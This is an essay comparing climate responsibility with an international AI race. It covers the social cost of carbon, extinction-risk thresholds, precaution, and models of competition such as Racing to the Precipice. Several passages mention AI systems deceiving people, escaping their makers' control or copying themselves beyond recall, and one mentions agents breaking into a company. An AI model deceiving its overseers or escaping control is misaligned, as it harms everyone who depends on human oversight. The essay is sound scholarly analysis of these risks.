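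The main difference in who gets hurt is that warming threatens a typical American less than it threatens a farmer in the tropics, while an AI catastrophe would threaten both with the same loss. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore have a strong reason to be careful with AI, and foreigners would benefit from its caution.

If a disaster killed everyone, about 96% of the deaths would be outside the United States. By comparison, roughly two-thirds of the dollar damage from American emissions falls abroad. Deaths and dollars are different measures, but in either case a government that counted only losses at home would miss most of the harm.

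A catastrophe might also kill some people and spare others. If someone used AI to design a virus, countries with vaccine factories and good hospitals would probably lose fewer people. The country with the best AI might develop defences first. In such a disaster, the racing state would suffer less than others, as heavy emitters do from climate change.

### Should a government count foreign damage?

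American administrations have disagreed for more than fifteen years about whether the *social cost of carbon*, an estimate in dollars of the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide, should include harm to the whole world or only to the United States. Officials use the estimate to judge regulations. A rule that costs industry $30 per ton of emissions it prevents looks worthwhile if a ton does $50 of damage, but not if it does $8.

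White House guidance from 2003, Circular A-4, told agencies to focus on domestic effects. The Obama administration nevertheless counted damage worldwide. *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, attributes that choice to the global effect of carbon emissions. The first Trump administration went back to domestic damage, and the Biden administration restored the global count. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), except for the last row, which reflects a White House memorandum of May 2025.

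| Administration | Damage counted | Dollars per ton | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (2010) | Worldwide | 50 | 2.5% |
| First Trump (2019 power-plant rule) | United States | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% |
| Biden (2021) | Worldwide | 89 | 2.5% |
| Biden (2023) | Worldwide | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% |
| Second Trump (2025) | United States, unless the law requires more | No official figure | None |

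The Obama and Biden figures are for a ton emitted in 2030, and the rows use dollars from different years, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Each administration also published several values. The journalist Lisa Friedman, for example, gives $42 for Obama, less than $5 for the first Trump administration and $190 for Biden.

The first Trump administration's figure was low partly because it left out harm to foreigners and partly because it used a high discount rate. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future damage. At 2%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 3% it counts as about $5, and at 7% as about 12 cents. A high rate therefore reduces the weight given to harm to future people, much as counting only domestic damage leaves out harm to foreigners.

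Supporters of a domestic figure argue that Americans pay for American regulations and should know what they get in return. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the argument that a purely global figure does not show them this. That is a good reason to report the domestic benefit, but officials need not ignore benefits to other countries. Supporters of a global figure reply that damage abroad affects Americans too, and that if the United States counts harm to others, other countries may do the same and cut emissions that harm Americans. Their opponents doubt that others would fully reciprocate.

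Both sides argue mostly about American interests. If reciprocity were the only reason to count harm to foreigners, a government could stop counting it whenever other countries did not reciprocate. But a negative duty, meaning a duty not to harm others, does not depend on reciprocity. Even Miller requires impartiality about such duties, and an official who values a flooded Bangladeshi home at zero is not being impartial.

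In a May 2025 memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it and to look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. He also told them not to put a dollar value on the harm because, he said, the uncertainties were too great. These included whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. But leaving the harm out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, for Americans as well as for foreigners.

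In February 2026 the Trump administration repealed the climate standards for all vehicles and the scientific finding they rested on. President Trump said this would save Americans $1.3 trillion. The government's own analyses put the costs at between hundreds of billions and more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026). At the upper end, the repeal would cost Americans more than it saves them.

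A government that cared only about its own citizens might still cut emissions deeply. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?*, estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide does $226 of damage to the United States alone, more than the $190 the Biden administration estimated for the whole world. By their estimate, the country would gain from cutting its emissions by more than 80% even if no other country cut its own. Their estimates are far higher than conventional ones because they are based on changes in global temperature, which track extreme weather more closely than local temperatures do.

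Yet counting foreigners still makes a large difference. An earlier paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024), puts the worldwide damage at more than $1,200 a ton. If a measure cost Americans $500 for each ton it prevented, a government that counted only Americans would reject it, because it would save them only $226 a ton. The world as a whole would be more than $700 a ton better off.

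### Two thresholds for an AI race

The same gap can appear when a government decides how much AI risk to accept. The example below extends the carbon dispute to AI, using illustrative numbers.

Take a state of 342 million people, about the population of the United States, in a world of 8.2 billion. Racing would bring its citizens $100 trillion, or about $292,000 each, and bring foreigners nothing. It would also add some chance that everyone on Earth dies. Value each life at $10 million, which is in the range that American agencies use when they assess safety rules. The chance at which racing stops being worthwhile is then

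*p* = *G* / (*N* × *V*)

where *G* is the gain, *N* is the number of people the government counts and *V* is the value of a life. If it counts only its citizens, the possible loss is $3,420 trillion, and *p* is about 2.9%. If it counts everyone, the loss is $82,000 trillion, and *p* is about 0.12%. The first threshold is 24 times the second, which is the ratio of the world's population to the state's. (If the citizens received the money only in the case where they survived, the first threshold would be 2.8%.)

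The table gives expected gains and losses, in trillions of dollars, for three different risks.

| Added chance that everyone dies | The state's citizens | People abroad | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +97 | −79 | +18 |
| 1% | +66 | −786 | −720 |
| 4% | −37 | −3,143 | −3,180 |

At a 1% risk, each citizen gains $292,000 and bears a danger worth $100,000. Each foreigner faces the same danger and gains nothing. At any risk between 0.12% and 2.9%, racing is a net gain for the nation but a net loss for the world. A government in that range could serve its own citizens well and still do enormous harm to everyone else.

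If the risk is above 2.9%, racing is a mistake even for a government that cares about nobody abroad. It might still race if it misjudged the risk, or if the decision-makers expected to gain much more than $292,000 each.

Below 0.12%, the world gains in total, but foreigners still lose. At 0.1%, they lose $79 trillion, and the total is positive only because the citizens gain more. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be endangered for other people's profit will not accept this just because the total is positive.

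Several of the assumptions can be challenged, including the value placed on foreign lives. Economists usually infer the value of a life from what people pay to reduce small risks, and poor people can pay less. If each foreign life counted for $1 million, the worldwide threshold would rise from 0.12% to about 0.9%. But this would give people's lives less weight merely because they were poor, which is hard to defend when the question is whether they have been wronged. Even the higher threshold would not close the gap.

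Using the same method for the death of a whole population is also doubtful. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values her life at $10 million by this measure, but we can infer little from her choice about how bad it would be if her family, her country and everyone else died with her. If that would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, both thresholds should be lower.

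The example also ignores future people. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing them from existing is a loss. If it is, and ten future people would have lived for every person alive now, both thresholds would be eleven times lower, at about 0.27% and 0.011%. The ratio between them would stay the same if the state kept its share of the world's population. A nationalist who cared about future generations of his own nation would therefore have a strong reason for caution.

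The assumption that foreigners gain nothing is probably too pessimistic. If AI led to a cure that saved 10 million lives, that alone would be worth $100 trillion at the same value per life. But foreigners would have to gain as much per head as the state's citizens, about $292,000 each, to bring the worldwide threshold up to 2.9%. A separate question is whether a gain that large would cancel the wrong of endangering them without their consent.

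The example assumes that a disaster would kill all of the racing state's citizens along with everyone else. If the state could protect nine-tenths of them, its own threshold would rise from 2.9% to about 29%, while the worldwide threshold would hardly change. Foreigners therefore have more to fear from a racing state that expects most of its citizens to survive.

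## Is putting foreigners at risk as wrong as harming them?

The example of the two thresholds treated a 1% chance of death as a loss of $100,000, even for someone who goes on to live to ninety. Governments value safety this way, but the method may be a poor guide to who has wronged whom. Rising seas are already taking land from Tuvalu, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen, in which case nobody in Ghana will have died from it. A defender of racing could say that a heavy emitter has harmed foreigners, while a racing state has only worried them.

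Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some American physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that three of them studied the question and judged the disaster very unlikely, but ended their report by calling for further work. The US government went ahead with the test, taking a chance with everyone's life. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. The gamble left nobody in Peru any worse off, yet Peruvians would surely have had grounds to object if they had known about it.

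### Each tonne of carbon is a gamble too

Nobody can trace a death in a storm to one car. The weather is so unstable that a single trip can change where a storm forms much later, and it may prevent a death as easily as cause one. But overall, extra carbon dioxide makes deadly weather more likely. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, the philosopher John Broome (2024) argues that one person's emissions may do harm and certainly do *expected harm*. An act's expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. Broome estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

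Many small, separate risks can together make deaths almost certain. Suppose a million people live among a million small factories, and each factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one of them. About a thousand people will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. In another town of a million, a single plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding and killing everybody. The expected number of deaths is again a thousand, and each resident faces the same risk as in the first town, but most likely nobody will die.

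Emissions resemble the case of the first town, and an AI race resembles the second. Broome's method treats the two cases alike. Someone who thinks that only actual victims can complain will judge the first case more harshly, because a thousand families there will lose somebody. But the second town could disappear completely, with nobody left to rebuild.

Other philosophers doubt Broome's argument about individuals. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects that it condemns too much. *Climate Harms* puts more weight on the harm that emitters do collectively. A large state emits so much that it almost certainly does harm, so one can condemn its emissions without holding that merely imposing a risk is wrong. A verdict reached that way would not carry over to AI without a separate argument against imposing risks.

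A government has to decide whether to take a risk before it knows the outcome, so a rule that forbade only the risks that end in harm would give it no guidance. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still acted wrongly, although he has no injured child to compensate. So one can hold that imposing a risk is as forbidden as causing harm, but that the two create different duties afterwards.

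The case for acting in advance is stronger when the harm would be irreparable. Courts can usually wait until someone causes damage and then make him pay for it. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that this approach falls short when the injury is irreparable, and cites American workplace and environmental safety standards, which do more than balance the cost of injuries against the cost of avoiding them.

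The climate case also involves risk. Broome (2013) warns in *A small chance of disaster* that the choice most likely to turn out well can still be a mistake if it brings even a small chance of catastrophe. Some writers think this chance is the most important consideration in climate policy, but Broome replies that we cannot know whether they are right without a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be. So part of the complaint Tuvaluans can make against heavy emitters is already about harms that may never happen, and that part applies directly to AI.

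Even a tiny risk from AI can amount to a large expected harm. Häggström supposes that a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The toll rises to 10 billion if one also counts the 10 quadrillion future people who might live on Earth, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But Häggström does not think the calculation settles the matter, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can make almost anything look forbidden, including crossing the street. He also thinks that arguing about people in the distant future is a detour if AI might kill everyone alive now.

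### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

No laboratory can measure the odds. The available figures are judgements, and people have collected them in different ways.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The participants argued with one another for months, but the gap hardly narrowed.

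The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question asked about these outcomes resulting from a failure to control advanced AI, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied. The survey took place before most of the recent progress in AI, so it doesn't show what the same people would say now.

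Individual estimates go much higher. In 2023 Dario Amodei put the danger at 10% to 25%. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Mattila interviewed for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits. Others regard the idea as fantasy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no agreed figure for loss of control and describes experts as divided.

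People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. In a 2022 survey cited in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, over a third of researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century, but someone can think this possible and still very unlikely. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that many people dismiss the danger altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. He thinks the larger problem is the power that such systems would give to whoever has them, because they would make dangerous technologies easier to create.

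Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about three times the 0.12% at which racing stopped being worthwhile for the world in the earlier example. However, the superforecasters were estimating the total danger from AI, while the example concerned only the danger that one state's racing adds. If that racing accounted for only a tenth of the total, the added danger would be below the threshold by the superforecasters' estimate, but still about four times the threshold by the AI researchers' estimate of 5%.

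### Acting without knowing the odds

Economists speak of risk when they can estimate the probabilities and of uncertainty when they cannot. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner notes in *Ethics and climate change* (2010) that most of the probabilities in United Nations climate reports come from expert judgement, so a sceptic could call even climate change uncertain in this sense. The sceptic has a better case with AI, where experts' probability estimates range from under 1% to over 50%. But Gardiner doesn't think missing probabilities justify inaction, since people choose careers and spouses without them.

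He defends a limited version of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a serious threat can justify preventive action before anyone has proved it. (States also dispute its standing in law.) His version uses the *maximin* rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would be a foolish rule for everyday life. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, although the second might pay more than twice as much and could cost only one point. Gardiner borrows from the philosopher John Rawls some conditions under which the rule makes sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they are:

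1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI meets the first condition because estimates vary widely, and an AI catastrophe is plainly an unacceptable outcome. The fourth condition is disputed. Hopster finds that scholars generally agree a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution, and critics of AI risk deny that an AI catastrophe is one.

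The second condition is the hardest to meet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it limits the principle to trivial cases, and that it fails for climate change because cutting emissions costs so much. Gardiner answers that the loss may matter little if it consists of luxuries. If the world could avoid catastrophic warming and guarantee everyone a decent life by getting its luxury goods two years later, few people should mind, however many dollars those goods are worth. This answer works less well for AI. Someone with an incurable disease will care a great deal about a cure, even if a rich American cares little about a better phone. And if one country slows down while others carry on, that may not guarantee a safe minimum.

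*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case so much weight. Someone may decide pessimistically because nobody has exact probabilities, or may give more weight to terrible outcomes even when the probabilities are exact. The second reason would still apply if every expert agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 1%. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project, arguing that precaution is a collection of different practices, such as those navigators use, with no single principle behind them.

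In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, Henry Shue argues that governments have to act, whatever the exact odds, if the possible loss is massive, its likelihood passes a certain threshold and prevention does not cost too much. His argument does not require people to be indifferent to the gains from taking the risk. To pass the threshold, scientists have to understand the mechanism that would cause the loss, and the conditions that set it off have to be building up. This excludes idle fears, such as all the oxygen on Earth bursting into flame, because we know of no way that could happen. Shue adds that an unknown probability is not necessarily small, since it may be unknown for other reasons.

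The mechanism behind climate change is clear. *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue, 2015) cites evidence from observations, theory, computer models and the Earth's history that carbon dioxide is a cause. Scientists may not know every condition that would make Greenland's ice sheet melt, but they have good evidence that the build-up of carbon dioxide is necessary for this and several other disasters. Stopping emissions would therefore prevent these disasters even if the other conditions remained unknown.

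AI researchers have weaker evidence than this. They can explain how a highly capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and experiments have shown current systems deceiving people. OpenAI's agents did break into another company. So parts of the mechanism are visible, and the conditions for it are growing as systems become more capable and more independent. But nobody has observed a machine that could overpower humanity, and there is no equivalent of the geological record. A sceptic can accept every experimental result and still deny that the same behaviour on a larger scale would be catastrophic.

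Shue's reasoning about necessary conditions may help here, although he does not apply it to AI. A machine takeover and the human misuse that worries Nielsen would happen in different ways, but both require very capable systems. A government unsure which to fear could reduce both dangers by slowing the development of such systems. This doesn't prove that either danger is real.

People who understand a technology incompletely can also miss its dangers. In 1954 American designers expected the thermonuclear bomb Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. They knew more about fusion than almost anyone alive, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout gave more than a thousand people serious radiation exposure. Many of them were Marshall Islanders, who had no vote in the United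 States.

Shue was similarly surprised by the West Antarctic ice sheet. His original argument left aside its collapse because scientists did not think it likely this century. In 2014 new research found that the collapse had already begun and was irreversible, though it would probably take two or three centuries. He concluded that the last opportunity to prevent a disaster can pass unnoticed, long before the disaster itself. The same could happen with AI if a dangerous system copied itself beyond its makers' reach, or if a firm published a model it could not recall.

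In 2015, Shue could rely on Citigroup analysts who thought that moving away from fossil fuels was affordable and would eventually save money. A country can replace coal plants with wind turbines and still have electricity. Advanced AI may have no comparable substitute if people want it for something no other technology can do. Precaution would then delay that benefit. Shue accepts that this kind of loss could be decisive, since he says we should not spend money on the climate if we need it to save people from starving.

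### What delay would cost foreigners

Sunstein objects more broadly that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, since regulating a technology has dangers and so does leaving it alone. If advanced AI would cure malaria or make poor countries rich, a government that slows it down to protect foreigners may leave many of them to die.

About 60 million people die each year, around 95% of them outside the United States. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would result in roughly 6 million more deaths. If all 8.2 billion people died, the toll would be about 1,400 times as large, so counting only lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

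The length of delay one should accept therefore depends on which forecast is right. If the total danger is 0.38%, removing all of it would justify a delay of at most about five years. If the danger is 5%, the limit is nearly seventy years. A delay that made nobody safer would mean 6 million more deaths a year. The calculation favours delay by assuming that a pause would reduce the risk and by ignoring the benefits of growth. It also works against delay, because it leaves out future generations and counts an eighty-year-old's loss of five more years as equal to the death of a child.

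Defenders of precaution can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. With AI, the risks are unequal because a delayed cure still helps everyone who comes later, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument holds for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help people who die waiting for the cure.

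The philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm people overrides its weaker duty to do them good. On this view, the United States would wrong Ghanaians if its AI killed them, but would wrong them less, or not at all, if it was slow to invent a medicine for them. This fits the negative duty in step 1. But the view becomes harder to maintain as the number of people affected grows, and most people would think that a government that blocked a finished vaccine was doing more than failing to help.

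Writing about climate change, Simon Caney argues that the benefits of risking catastrophe go almost entirely to those who take the risk, while the damage falls hardest on people whose basic rights already lack protection. His argument works for luxury emissions but is less convincing for AI, because a cure developed with AI could benefit the poor more than anyone. But a racing state can't justify endangering Ghanaians by citing medicines that its firms will sell at prices few Ghanaians can afford.

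A government could also slow down selectively, for example by letting firms keep building systems that design drugs and restricting only the general-purpose systems that might escape control. This would reduce the harm from delay if the medical benefits do not depend on the most general systems, which is uncertain.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

The strongest case for AI also appeals to the risk of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that humanity faces so many other threats to its survival that the hope of AI saving us is worth some risk. He calls the largest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI that person's "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2%. Häggström declines to name a figure but says his is far below the present danger.

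He warns against applying any such figure to one AI model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for those of every rival firm. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance of humanity surviving them all would be slightly under a half. This assumes that each release carries the full 2% and that the risks are independent. They probably aren't independent, since surviving one release is some evidence that the next is safer. But a race encourages firms to judge releases one at a time, because each competitor considers its own next step.

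Häggström wrote in August 2025, just before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model. No catastrophe has followed, but that doesn't refute him, just as the first nuclear test didn't show that the physicists had been wrong to worry. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and he thinks their current tests cannot show this. Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet, a clever enough system might deceive them, and they have to run the system inside the company to test it.

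Häggström's opening example is a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes. The jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström notes that AI companies are gambling with far more lives, at unknown odds, without asking. (AI could also bring far greater benefits than five minutes saved.) Shue similarly distinguishes choosing to climb a mountain from making someone else climb it.

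Asking everyone for consent is impossible in practice. Each patient may refuse medical treatment, but if each of 8 billion people could veto a technology, there would be hardly any new technology. If they could not, some would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit such projects. He wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

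Häggström directs this argument mainly at companies. If we apply it to states, we face the problem that Haines raised, because even an ideal American election would settle only what Americans accept. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the odds are excellent, and a state would likewise need permission from the foreigners it puts at risk, which its own citizens cannot give.

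## How much of the danger does each state cause?

If American and Chinese firms both rush to build advanced AI, they both add to the danger a Ghanaian faces. To say what either state has done to her, she needs a way to work out its share of that danger. Tuvaluans have this problem on a larger scale, because almost every country has added to the warming that threatens them. Climate scientists can mostly solve their problem because the effects of carbon dioxide are unusually simple to add up, with each tonne causing about the same warming.

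### Why blame for warming can be divided

The IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide people emit warms the Earth's surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Warming is nearly proportional to total emissions. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel. A tonne emitted in Manchester in 1880 therefore caused about as much warming as one emitted in Shanxi in 2020, and a state that emitted a fifth of the total caused about a fifth of the warming from carbon dioxide.

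The world emits about 42.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year (Friedlingstein et al., *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, 2026), which adds nearly 0.02°C of warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) puts total human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, though that figure also reflects methane and other pollutants.

Carbon Brief, a climate news site, counted 509 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the United States between 1850 and 2021, including emissions from clearing forests. At the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne, these emissions caused about 0.23°C of warming. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.14°C to 0.32°C, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the American share of the total, because a higher or lower rate would change every country's contribution by the same proportion.

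The share depends on which emissions one counts. The table row that includes forests uses Carbon Brief's count, and the other rows are rounded from national fossil fuel data.

| Emissions counted | United States | China | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels since 1750 | 24% | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Fossil fuels and forests, 1850–2021 | 20% | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Fossil fuels since 1990 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 2% |
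| Fossil fuels in a recent year | 13% | 32% | 8% | 1% |

The United States has emitted the most carbon since the start of the industrial age, but China has emitted the most since 1990, the year of the first IPCC report. Counting from 1990 instead of the industrial age lowers Britain's share of emissions from 4% to 1% and raises India's from 3% to 8%. Whether a state should answer for what it emitted before people understood the harm is a question about climate debt.

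Trade complicates the count further. If a factory in China makes a washing machine for a family in Leeds, the usual method counts the emissions as Chinese, because the factory is in China. Counting by consumption assigns them to Britain. This raises Britain's annual emissions by roughly 40% and America's by about a tenth, and lowers China's by about a tenth. Good trade data go back only to 1990, so nobody can count this way for the whole industrial age. There is a case for each method, since the family in Leeds gets the washing machine but the Chinese government decides how the factory gets its power.

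Matthew Jones of the University of East Anglia and his colleagues estimated in 2023 that the United States had caused about 17% of the warming from carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide together, and China about 12%. Methane mostly disappears from the air within a couple of decades, so adding up the tonnes emitted since 1850 does not show how much warming it has caused.

Dividing the damage is also harder than dividing the warming. Suppose that damage rises with the square of the warming, so that 1°C does one unit of damage and 2°C does four. If two groups of countries cause 1°C each, removing either group's warming would prevent three units of damage. Counting three units against each group gives six, but the total is only four. Abrupt changes, such as a sudden increase in Antarctic melting, also become more likely as the world warms, according to the IPCC. With AI, the difficulty of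 dividing the damage becomes the main problem.

### Does one emitter make any difference?

In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a fuel-hungry car on a Sunday, just for fun. He considered many moral principles and found none that showed the drive to be wrong. Climate change would happen without it, he argued, and no single drive could cause it. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is going to flood anyway.

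John Nolt replied in 2011 with a crude estimate of the harm done by an average American's lifetime emissions. He put them at about one two-billionth of total emissions. If warming seriously harms or kills four billion people over the next thousand years, that American's share is two people. Nolt concluded that the average American is responsible for the suffering or death of one or two others.

The Sunday driver could answer that a share of a total is not the same as a difference made. If ten people push a car off a cliff and eight would have been enough, each has a tenth share of the result, but none of them made a difference to it. Broome's idea of expected harm is a better reply, since it depends only on how an act changes the odds. In Shelly Kagan's well-known example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and reorders whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how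 many birds farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers the order of a crate, and no customer knows whether he will be the one. So each purchase leads, on average, to one more chicken. The argument depends on the butcher's habits. If he always throws away a few spare birds, a customer may know that his purchase won't trigger an order.

Sinnott-Armstrong aimed his objection at individuals and thought that governments did have a duty to act on climate change. A country that has emitted a fifth of the total cannot plausibly claim that its share is too small to matter. Denmark could try to make that claim, since it emits less than a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide each year, but a thousandth is about 42 million tonnes.

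Nolt's method gives each emitter a share of the total, and Broome's measures the difference each one makes. The two methods give about the same result for warming. The United States has emitted about a fifth of the total, and if it had emitted none, warming from carbon dioxide would be about a fifth lower. For AI, the results can be very different.

### Why AI risk resists the method

One failure may be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. If an American system escaped control and killed everyone, it would make no difference how carefully Chinese firms had built theirs. Carbon emissions are different because each country's emissions add to the total.

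Economists who model AI races disagree about whose conduct creates the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the risk depends only on the most advanced technology, so a firm that trails its rival adds no direct danger, though it may push the leader to go further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that every leading laboratory adds its own danger. China's best models trail America's, so nearly all the direct danger would come from American firms under the first assumption, but Chinese firms would add to it under the second. No experiment has settled which assumption is more accurate.

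Rivals also affect each other's caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players were much more likely to take the unsafe option if their rival had taken it in the previous round. The players were not running AI companies, so the result is only suggestive. But if states behave the same way, China and the United States each cause some of the other's recklessness.

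The same act of racing could also have very different effects on a rival in different years, whereas a tonne of carbon does roughly the same thing whenever someone emits it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of what safety research can handle. In one possible outcome, firms that are level with each other both pause while their capabilities are only slightly beyond that limit, but race once they are far beyond it. The model is mainly about companies, though it may also fit the United States and China.

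### How competition creates danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) contains the best-known model of an AI race. It has *n* teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, because the model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome.

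A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. That cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

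*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full care, but five still produce a 60% chance.

More competitors usually mean more danger in this model. But if each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer when capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

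In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would win anyway. The race therefore creates all the danger, even though only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. The loser may never have built anything dangerous, but competing with it made the winner careless. If the United States won such a race and lost control of its AI, it would be odd to say that China had contributed nothing to the disaster.

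In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

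They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris 2026, an account from the school where two of the three economists work).

Joining a dangerous race can be rational for a single firm. Suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Its rivals are already creating a 10% chance of catastrophe, so if it stays out, its expected value is −100. If it joins, the chance rises to 12%, but it wins half the time when there is no catastrophe. Its expected value is then −120 + (0.88 × 50), or −76, which is bad but still better than staying out. If all the firms stopped, each would have an expected value of 0. States could reason in the same way, though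 that may not excuse them.

The effect of extra competitors is less certain than either model suggests. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that risk can be highest with two rivals. In his model, the only downside of restraint is a lower chance of winning, and the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. If *N* rivals start level, the advantage that one gains by loosening its restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This is 0.25 for two rivals and 0.16 for five, since a small change is less likely to decide a crowded contest. If catastrophe matters much more to the players than winning, more rivals therefore mean more caution. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model, which gives the opposite result because it makes different assumptions about resources and risk. His 2025 result is the more worrying one for a contest between the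 United States and China.

That earlier model also makes blame hard to assign, because all the players end up with the same level of restraint even if some care much more about winning than others. Whether a given level of restraint can last depends on the player who cares most about winning. Suppose a cautious state would keep strict limits, but loosens them to keep up with a reckless one. An observer who looked only at their conduct would attribute the danger equally to both, although the cautious state would have behaved much better against a different rival.

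### Dividing fifteen points between two states

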